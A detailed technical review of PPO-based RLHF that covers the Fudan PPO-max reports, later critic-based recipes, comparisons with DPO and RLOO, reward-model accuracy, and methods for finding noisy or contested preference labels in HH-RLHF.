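Overlap with PPO-max doesn't prove that a toolkit took its choices from Fudan. The pretraining-text loss, for example, came from InstructGPT. The *PPO Trainer* manual page for Hugging Face's widely used TRL library cites OpenAI's early work on RLHF and the implementation guides by Huang and colleagues, but neither Fudan report. PaddleNLP, Baidu's language-model toolkit, describes reward normalization and the pretraining loss as common ways to stabilize PPO, and credits its implementation to a Peking University project.

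For the values that the Fudan report omits, other toolkits' defaults are plausible starting points for a reproduction, though the Fudan group may have used different ones. By default, Swift clips the critic's loss at 0.2 and uses a KL coefficient of 0.05 with $\lambda = 0.95$. verl's Chinese configuration guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists a default gradient limit of 1.0 and no learning-rate warmup.

### Six changes to the critic-based recipe

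Qi and colleagues argue that critic-based training of language models is often unstable because of how trainers build and use the critic. They started from verl's June 2026 PPO code and changed one component at a time, keeping most changes as they went.

The controlled test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A sound method should reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on such a small, easy set, so a failure would suggest a problem with the optimization. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds, or about 1,000 answers per problem. To detect overfitting, the test also measured accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

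With ordinary PPO and $\lambda = 1$, the training reward rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues replaced PPO's clip on the probability ratio with DPPO, which limits the absolute change in a token's probability. With PPO's usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases past 1.2 percent for a token that starts at 1 percent, while a token that starts at 90 percent can rise to 100. With a DPPO limit of 0.05, the same tokens could rise to 6 and 95 percent. Training with DPPO was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at 0.99, where the critic's errors affect the advantages. Qi and colleagues kept 0.99 as a stress test for the next steps.

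The collapse doesn't show that PPO-max would fail on this task, because their objective had no KL penalty.

**Bounded predictions.** An ordinary critic can predict any number, and theirs made predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1, which a critic predicting the average outcome should never do. They passed the critic's raw output $z$ through

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right).$$

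With rewards between 0 and 1, the bounded head maps a raw output of 0 to 0.5, 1 to 0.75, and 10 to about 0.97. With this head, the stress test became stable and the training reward approached 1. PPO-max's value-loss clipping limits how fast predictions change, but not how far they can eventually go. PPO-max could use the bounded head because it clips rewards to a known range, but the head's range would need extra room at both ends for the KL penalties.

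**Real outcomes as targets.** Trainers often build the critic's target partly from its own old predictions, so a critic can fit the target well and still predict the actual reward badly. Qi and colleagues saw this when the critic's explained variance, the share of the target's variation that its predictions account for, quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. They kept $\lambda = 0.99$ for the policy's advantages but trained the critic on the final reward, which made training steadier and faster. The first Fudan report already defines the critic's target as the sum of the real rewards, so PPO-max as described there has this feature.

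Qi and colleagues object to advantage normalization because it enlarges small advantages, which should shrink towards zero as the policy comes to solve nearly every problem. Arora and Zanette object for much the same reason. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and reduced overfitting on the AIME problems. The gain was modest on a larger set of 40,300 problems, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training that had not yet converged. They still recommend leaving normalization out by default.

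**Extra information for the critic.** Trainers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy doesn't have. Giving it the correct answer to each problem sped up learning on the small set, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. On the larger set, the same information improved AIME accuracy. Chat training usually has no reference answer, although a written rubric could take its place. In one test, showing the critic rubrics improved its predictions but not the policy.

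**A length-dependent λ.** A fixed $\lambda$ below 1 leaves the final reward with very little influence on the early tokens of long answers. For an answer of $L$ tokens, Qi and colleagues set

$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}, \qquad \alpha = 0.4.$$

The weight of the final error for the first token is then about $e^{-2.5}$, or 8 percent, at almost any length. For 200 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.9875, and for 10,000 tokens it is 0.99975. By this rule, PPO-max's value of 0.9 would suit an answer of 25 tokens. With the length-dependent setting, the model learned faster than with $\lambda = 1$ and overfitted less than with a fixed 0.99. The tests used long mathematical solutions, so 0.4 may not be the best value for chat.

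In larger experiments, Qi and colleagues compared the full recipe with a strong critic-based baseline that already used DPPO, real outcomes as targets and a length-dependent $\lambda$. The two differed only in the bounded predictions and the raw advantages. The new recipe did better on the 40,300 problems and with two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With one of these models, the baseline's AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. The recipe also matched or beat a critic-free method that compares 16 answers to each problem.

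The evidence on critic pretraining is mixed. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it in the small test, where they updated both models from the first round. In the larger experiments, they trained the critic alone for the first 15 rounds in all their critic-based methods, but they don't report a comparison without this phase. They also describe VC-PPO, a 2025 method for long answers that pretrains the critic to reduce its initial errors. The Fudan group's recommendation may therefore matter more when the critic learns slowly or each round contains few answers, as in the group's own experiments.

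Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and rubric rewards, that the recipe requires a known reward range, and that equal numbers of answers don't mean equal computation or memory, since a critic adds to both. They didn't test a reward model trained on human comparisons, where a more accurate critic could also help the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the critic learns to predict the reward model's score whether or not that score is right.

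## How the PPO-max models performed, and how the claims held up

To test whether stable training had produced better models, Zheng and colleagues compared their PPO-max models with the SFT models they had started from, in English and in Chinese. Each model wrote one answer to each held-out prompt, and the researchers asked annotators which answer they preferred. GPT-4 then judged the answers in the same way.

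On English harmlessness prompts, the annotators preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent. On English helpfulness prompts, they preferred PPO-max 44 percent of the time and SFT 30 percent. The rest were presumably ties. The Chinese PPO-max model also beat its SFT model on both kinds of prompt, though the report shows those results only in a chart. GPT-4's verdicts were similar, with more ties on harmlessness and a larger gain on helpfulness than in the annotators' verdicts.

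In one printed example, a user asked for a scam aimed at old people. The English SFT model outlined a fake charity, while the PPO-max model refused and explained why. In another, a user suggested in Chinese that depression is only a passing bad mood. The SFT model agreed, while the PPO-max model corrected the mistake before giving advice. The abstract goes further and claims that the models often grasp the deeper meaning of a query and can "hit people's souls directly", but the only evidence for this is a handful of dialogues.

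### Missing sample sizes and a missing baseline

Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, confidence intervals, or results from more than one random seed. If the annotators had judged 100 prompts, the 57-point lead on harmlessness would have a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could hardly explain it. The 14-point lead on helpfulness would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, which is too large to rule out chance. That lead would reach two standard errors with roughly 150 prompts.

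Length may also have influenced the helpfulness result. The group praises its PPO-max models for more informative answers, and in its published English helpfulness examples, their answers are clearly longer than the SFT model's. Reward models and annotators both tend to favour longer answers, so without a comparison at equal length, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better content.

All the models also answered with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens already in the answer less likely to appear again. This setting is common and was applied to both sides of each comparison, but it suppresses one symptom of pattern collapse, so the test is a poor check for that problem.

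The main gap is that the final evaluation has no vanilla PPO model. It shows that PPO-max improved on supervised fine-tuning, as other versions of PPO had already done at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that the added choices produced better answers than vanilla PPO would have, for example with early stopping. The group's only win rate for vanilla PPO comes from its exploratory runs, so the evidence that PPO-max is better than vanilla PPO is about stability.

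### The comparison with ChatGPT

Zheng and colleagues also compared their models with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), using GPT-4 as the judge. They tested only harmlessness and reported the defeat rate, the share of prompts on which ChatGPT's answer won.

| Language | SFT model's defeat rate | PPO-max model's defeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 24% |
| Chinese | 37% | 29% |

The English improvement is large. The Chinese improvement is 8 points, a difference that would need about 275 prompts per sample to reach two standard errors if the two rates came from separate samples. A defeat rate can also fall because a model ties more often, which can easily happen when both models politely refuse the same harmful request.

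The introduction says that PPO-max, tested on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, achieved "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", but the results section says that the models "still lag behind" it. The results section is more reliable because it describes the actual comparison, which tested only harmlessness and so couldn't establish comparable alignment in general. The evaluation also doesn't identify any result as coming from a 13-billion-parameter model.

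### C-Eval and the pretraining loss

A chat model can become more pleasant while losing knowledge or skill, which researchers call the alignment tax. To measure it, the group tested its Chinese models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects at four levels of difficulty. Scores fell after PPO, but fell less with PPO-ptx, which adds the loss on pretraining text. The group shows the scores only in a bar chart and doesn't state the size of the decline in the text.

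The PPO-max model in this test may have been trained without the pretraining loss. If the one in the preference tests was too, the gains in annotator preference and the recovery on C-Eval came from different models. The group doesn't report how annotators rated PPO-ptx.

The alignment tax isn't inevitable. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each of five preference datasets. Their stated objective has a KL penalty but no pretraining loss. On MMLU, an English multiple-choice test much like C-Eval, all five policies stayed within 0.6 points of the SFT model's 55.4. In other experiments, longer PPO training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but lowered scores on grade-school mathematics and on following precise instructions. A preference test like the Fudan group's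 would miss those declines.

### Whether the reward model sets the ceiling

Zheng and colleagues report that the reward model's quality "directly determines the upper bound of the policy model". Their main evidence is the 200-step reward model, which looked accurate but worked poorly for PPO, though they give no figures for those PPO results.

The 200-step reward model could have harmed training either through its rewards or through the critic, which started as a copy of it. But the choice of initial critic made little difference in later experiments, so the model probably gave poor rewards despite its accuracy.

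Accuracy counts only which answer in a pair scores higher, but PPO also responds to the size of the gap. For a reward $r$ and a KL coefficient $\eta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two answers that the SFT model writes equally often. With $\eta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.2 makes the better answer about 55 times as likely as the worse one. A gap of 0.01 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so their accuracy is the same.

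PPO-max's reward normalization would correct this if all the scores were simply small. It wouldn't help if the scores varied a lot between prompts but little between answers to the same prompt, because the standard deviation would then mostly reflect differences between prompts. The pairwise training loss can't prevent that, since it compares only answers to the same prompt. A briefly trained reward model may also have learned crude features, such as length, before subtler ones. The group didn't investigate these explanations.

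Later work supports the view that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, went further, reporting that moderately accurate reward models gave the best results. They used PPO to train three small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved versions of each after different amounts of training. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality, and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

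This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three other reward models, with accuracies of 70, 78 and 71 percent, judged the answers and no people did. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the best result. With so many candidates, noise alone would often make a reward model other than the most accurate one come out best. They acknowledge that they used a single dataset, one kind of reward model and only T5 policies.

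Ivison and colleagues ran a more convincing test because they measured the finished policies on 11 benchmarks. They trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, or on a mixture of six datasets. They first tested the reward models directly with RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, and with a best-of-16 test, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers from the SFT model. Then they used each reward model for PPO.

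| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | Mathematics after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The SFT model averaged 56.8, so PPO with every reward model improved the average, but the differences between the reward models were small. A reward model that scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench gave a slightly lower average after PPO. The reward model that did best in the best-of-16 test also gave the best average, but the runner-up in that test gave only the third-best.

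The differences were larger on single benchmarks than on average. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised mathematics accuracy by 5 points over the smaller one, and the 70-billion model trained on the mixture gave the best AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about 5 points. When Ivison and colleagues also took the PPO prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set, a 70-billion reward model raised accuracy from the SFT model's 46 percent to 62 percent. Reward models therefore seem to limit what PPO can achieve, but the limit depends on the task and the prompts.

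The claim that reward model quality sets an upper bound on the policy's performance is hard to test. These results contradict a simple version of it if quality means accuracy, but if quality means usefulness in PPO, the claim is close to true by definition. The Fudan experiment supports the more modest claim that a poor reward model can spoil a PPO run even when its accuracy looks fine.

The choice of preference data had a clearer effect. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO averaged 57.9 with comparisons from HH-RLHF, the dataset the Fudan group used for English, and 62.2 with comparisons from UltraFeedback.

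### An ablation on dialogue and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, mainly by researchers at Tsinghua University, measures how much PPO's implementation details contribute. The team started with an implementation that already clipped the critic's loss and used a batch of 64 answers. They then added three techniques one at a time: normalizing advantages, enlarging the batch, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. They tested dialogue on HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, and programming on APPS and CodeContest with CodeLlama 34B.

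| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

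The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model that was not used in training. The code columns show the share of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts.

On dialogue, the baseline achieved 94 percent of the total gain. On code, the baseline made the model much worse than the SFT model, but adding the three techniques made it clearly better than the SFT model. Careful PPO therefore mattered far more for code, the harder task. This weakens the case for careful PPO in the first Fudan report, which studied only dialogue, although a dialogue score of this kind could miss problems that people would notice.

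The Tsinghua team says the larger batch helped most. On the introductory problems, advantage normalization added 20 points and the larger batch 4, but normalization mostly made up for the baseline's drop below the SFT model. Most of the improvement beyond the SFT model came from the other two techniques. Since the team added the techniques in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what each would do alone.

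The moving reference model conflicts with PPO-max, which compares the policy with a frozen copy of the SFT model throughout. After each update, the reference parameters become

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-a)\,\theta,$$

with $a$ just below 1. If $a = 0.99$ and the policy stopped changing, the reference would cover half the distance to it in about 69 updates. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves and no longer limits how far it can go. On code, where test cases check each program, the policy can move a long way safely, and the technique helped. On dialogue it added 0.002, which is too little to justify giving up a fixed limit.

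The team also varied the KL coefficient on HH-RLHF. The reward was 0.705 without a penalty, 0.720 at 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. Removing the penalty lowered the reward only slightly from its peak, which seems to contradict the Fudan group's view that the penalty is critical. But the team kept the version of each policy that scored highest on validation data, which works like early stopping and could have hidden a collapse late in training.

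### PPO without the critic

The Fudan group tried to make PPO work by adding design choices, while *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for removing them. PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, where one bad update can be disastrous. RLHF starts from a good SFT model that already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so large, destructive updates should be rare.

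They first tested parts of PPO separately on HH-RLHF with Llama 7B. Removing the clip did no harm, and the clip was active less than 5 percent of the time. This agrees with the Fudan finding that the clipping value hardly mattered. The reward also rose with each increase in $\lambda$, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. PPO-max uses 0.9, which is in the range where raising $\lambda$ increased the reward, and the Tsinghua team used 1. These results are based on the reward used in training, so they don't prove that the answers improved.

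The next step was to drop the critic and treat the whole answer as a single action. In their method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the policy writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, their advantages are about 0.67, 0.13, −0.13 and −0.67. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. The method needs three models in memory, where PPO needs four, but it has to generate several answers to each prompt.

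Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with reference answers. For HH-RLHF, these were the answers that annotators had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic but sets $\lambda = 1$ and removes clipping. REINFORCE has no critic and subtracts a running average of past rewards from each reward. DPO is direct preference optimization.

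| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

On HH-RLHF with Llama, most of the improvement from PPO to REINFORCE came from raising $\lambda$ while keeping the critic. Removing the critic added 3 points, and comparing several answers added 9 more. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a low $\lambda$ and for comparing several answers than against using a critic.

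The PPO baseline also looks weak. Its answers on HH-RLHF averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, and a model that answers in one short sentence will lose many comparisons on helpfulness. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study over-optimization or check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

Ahmadian and colleagues kept one part of PPO-max, the KL penalty, in RLOO. They call it crucial because the model's text becomes less coherent without it.

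### Different verdicts on the same data

All three comparisons included HH-RLHF and DPO.

| Comparison | Starting model | PPO | DPO | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 57 | 55 | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers, % |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13 billion | 57.9 | 57.8 | Average over 11 benchmarks |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama, 7 billion | 32.0 | 61.9 | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers, % |

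The first and last rows use nearly the same measure, with GPT-4 as the judge. Between them, DPO's results differ by 7 points and PPO's by 25. The starting models differ, and the two groups may have counted ties differently, but these differences would affect DPO as well. PPO's results seem to depend much more on who implemented it, as the Fudan group had claimed when it began its study.

A well-implemented PPO has a modest advantage over DPO in dialogue. In the Tsinghua team's direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, and human raters preferred PPO by 45 to 29. With 100 prompts, neither gap quite reaches two standard errors. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about 60 percent of the pairs, which is also a reason to be cautious about the Fudan group's GPT-4 results.

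Across Ivison and colleagues' five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. They list safety among PPO's main gains, at 2.3 points, but nearly all of that comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher on safety. On the other four, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average. The researchers also warn that PPO takes much more computation than DPO, though they didn't measure the difference.

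PPO's clearest wins came on programming problems. On CodeContest, the Tsinghua team's PPO model solved 22.4 percent of the test problems, while its DPO model solved none and produced many meaningless code snippets. The reward came from test cases, not a reward model, so PPO didn't face the reward-model errors that PPO-max was designed to withstand.

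## Measuring how strong or doubtful a preference label is

PPO-max limits the damage from a reward model's mistakes. In the second report, Wang and colleagues looked for the source of those mistakes, starting with the labels. A reward model learns to predict its annotators' choices, and annotators often disagree.

### How often annotators agree

Wang and colleagues cite findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 percent of comparisons and that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent. Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time.

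The companies chose their annotators differently, which may explain part of the gap. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic judged its workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and didn't filter them by agreement. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data, so a few people's habits could affect the whole dataset. OpenAI used a screening test to pick its team of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a separate group, whose labels were never used in training, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, even more often than that team did.

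Agreement also depends on how hard the pair is to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers compared summaries themselves and agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs and 80 percent on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. More care therefore removes some disagreement, although people who discuss a comparison may also just adopt each other's opinion.

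An agreement rate doesn't translate directly into an error rate. If every pair has a right answer and two people each find it independently with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This equals 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.75, so each person is wrong about a quarter of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would be wrong 37 percent of the time. And if 26 percent of the pairs were obvious and people chose at random on the rest because neither response was better, agreement would again be 63 percent, with no errors in the ordinary sense.

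None of these calculations identifies the doubtful labels, though collecting more labels for each pair would help. In OpenAI's summarization data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, at three times the labelling cost. The Fudan group used extra reward models instead of extra annotators.

### Ten score gaps for one pair

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, shuffling the data into a different order for each. For pair $i$, model $m$ gives the score gap

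$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i,y_w) - r_m(x_i,y_l),$$

which is positive when the model scores the annotator's choice higher. The preference strength of the pair is the mean of the ten gaps, and their standard deviation shows how much the models differ:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}.$$

Using gaps avoids a problem with combining raw scores from several reward models. The training loss fixes only the differences between scores, so one model's scores for a prompt may all be higher than another's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this can make the median score across models meaningless.

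Suppose the ten models give a pair the gaps 0.6, −0.4, −1.1, 0.2, −0.9, −0.3, −1.4, 0.1, −0.8 and −1.0. The preference strength is their mean, −0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.61. Three of the gaps are positive, which matches the annotator's label, and seven are negative. The measure is an average, although the group calls it voting, so one model with a large gap can outweigh the rest. For example, nine gaps of −0.1 and one of 2.0 would give a positive strength of 0.11.

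A strength of −0.5 is weak evidence against the label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a probability of 0.38, so about four annotators in ten would have made the same choice. The example pairs that Wang and colleagues print cover a much wider range of strengths.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
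| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

By the same formula, fewer than 3 annotators in 1,000 would prefer the non-answer about studying. This label is almost certainly a mistake.

### Incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs

About 25 percent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF had a negative mean gap, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Many others had a mean close to zero.

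When the group sorted the pairs by strength into 20 bins, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to disagree about very strong preferences and serious errors. But in the printed examples of strong preferences, all the models favour the same response. The mean of −5.86 lies almost eight standard deviations below zero, while the pair about running has a standard deviation roughly 80 times its mean. Differences in scale between models could produce the whole pattern. If one model's scores are spread 10 percent more widely than another's, their score gaps will differ by 0.9 on a pair with a strength of 9 and by 0.01 on a pair with a strength of 0.1.

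To check the measure against something other than the original labels, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation set, the tenth of the dataset they had kept out of training. They sorted these pairs by strength, split them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original annotator.

| Validation pairs | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| 500 strongest | 95.6% |
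| 500 with strength near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 weakest | 16.4% |

GPT-4's agreement with the labels rose with preference strength, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. In the weakest group, GPT-4 preferred the rejected answer, or at least didn't confirm the label, in 418 of 500 cases. But this group is only the weakest 3 percent of the roughly 17,000 validation pairs, so we can't infer much from it about a typical pair with a slightly negative strength.

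The group then divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next two were about 50 percent accurate, and those trained on the other six were much better. Wang and colleagues therefore call the weakest fifth of the data incorrect, the next fifth ambiguous and the rest normal.

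Training on only the strongest tenth of the pairs did not give the best model. The group suggests this is because these pairs may contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much else. For instance, if most of them contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, a model can get nearly all of them right by rewarding refusals, which won't help it choose between two recipes.

In another test, the group started with the weakest pairs and kept adding stronger ones, retraining each time. It took a large amount of good data to make up for the bad.

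The experiment with separate tenths is not fully independent of the ten models, because they had already sorted the data. If most annotators prefer longer answers and the ten models learn this, the weakest tenth will consist largely of pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter answer. A reward model trained on that tenth will learn that shorter is better and score below 50 percent on a validation set where most annotators preferred length, even if every annotator in the weakest tenth had good reasons for choosing brevity. The experiment shows that the ten models learned a rule that also holds for new labels, but it can't show that the labels breaking the rule are mistakes. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence for that, because GPT-4 wasn't specifically trained on these labels.

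### Mistakes that all ten models share

The group trained all ten models on the labels they were meant to check, but for only one pass through the data, which reduces the problem. During the first pass, accuracy on the training and validation sets rose almost together, so the models had memorized little. In later passes, only the training accuracy kept improving. Ten models trained for longer would probably have fitted many of the wrong labels, and fewer than 25 percent of the pairs would have come out negative.

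A consistent bias in the labels is harder to deal with. *CleanRM* (2026) presents a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, and it starts from the premise that noise rates generally can't be identified from that feedback alone. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 70 percent of similar pairs. The longer answer may be better, in which case 30 percent of the labels are wrong, or the shorter one may be better, in which case 70 percent are wrong. The labels are identical in both cases, so training more reward models on them can't show which is true. CleanRM therefore uses a small set of clean labels for calibration.

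The ten models are also very similar. The report mentions no difference except the order of the data. In the example with a mean of −0.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.19, so ten more shuffles would almost certainly produce a negative mean again. That rules out data order as the cause of the negative mean, but not an error from the pretrained model or the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much sharing a pretraining run affects agreement between reward models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, the 25 largest models were about equally accurate, at 69.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6, but they disagreed much more when choosing the best of 16 new answers. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same answer 55 percent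 of the time, compared with 44 percent for two models from different runs. Models also gave each other's top-ranked answers higher scores when they came from the same run. Agreement among the ten Fudan models therefore partly reflects their common starting point.

More varied models would help only to a limited extent. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy against five reward models from different pretraining runs, about half of its answers on the helpfulness task were lists, compared with 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. The reward models all made similar errors, so averaging them removed little of the error. Reinforcement learning had pushed those answers far from the training data, whereas preference strength is measured on pairs from the dataset itself, where the models should be more reliable. But if all ten models overrate length,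 they will still give a low preference strength to a correct label that favors a shorter answer, and the standard deviation will be small.

GPT-4 may also prefer longer answers, in which case its agreement with the reward models overstates how often they are right. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 91 percent of the comparisons in their final evaluations, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (93 percent). That is much higher than the 60 percent the Tsinghua team found, but it comes from comparing answers from different trained models, which may be easier than comparing two samples from one model.

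### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Preference strength assumes that each pair has one correct label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption on two datasets in which at least three people had labelled each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and found that factors such as vague prompts or the length and complexity of the answers influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements. In MultiPref, length played a part in 38 percent of cases, and factual or other errors in 14 percent. The samples were fairly small, and the three people who categorised the disagreements agreed only moderately, but the difference between length and errors is large.

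If 60 percent of people prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model that learned this exactly would score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the annotator was one of the other 40 percent, the pair's strength would be −0.41 and it would count among the doubtful ones. Flipping its label, one of the group's remedies for the weakest pairs, would replace a real opinion with the majority's. The standard deviation wouldn't show that people disagree, because it measures how much the models differ. Ten models that had all learned the 60–40 split exactly would have a standard deviation of zero.

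In practice, reward models don't even score the two answers in such a pair closer together than in other pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap between two answers could identify pairs on which people were strongly divided. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so divided pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps. The Fudan group's ambiguous class probably contains pairs like the two questions about running, where neither answer is better, while many contested pairs end up in the other two classes. Averaging ten models might improve the detector a little, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

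Training a reward model to predict the whole distribution of annotators' ratings gave better results. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but training it requires several annotators per pair. Language-model judges, like ordinary reward models, often picked a winner even when annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner on 73.8 percent of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1 percent of the pairs they agreed on. So a clear preference from GPT-4 on an HH-RLHF pair doesn't show that people would agree on it.

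A label can also look wrong when it is judged by a different standard from the one used to make it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini to look for pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. In HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe, and only 8 percent of the pairs met both conditions. A rejected answer in that dataset can just be the less helpful one. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gives one score for both standards, so its gap may be negative where they conflict.

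Annotators' inconsistent answers may not average out. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), their inconsistencies about harm lean towards permissive judgments. Ten models trained on such labels would learn this bias.

### Other ways of finding doubtful labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, agree with the Fudan group that the chance of a wrong label varies between examples. They used Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, which flagged 39 percent of samples in HH-RLHF, 6 percent in UltraFeedback and 1.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons.

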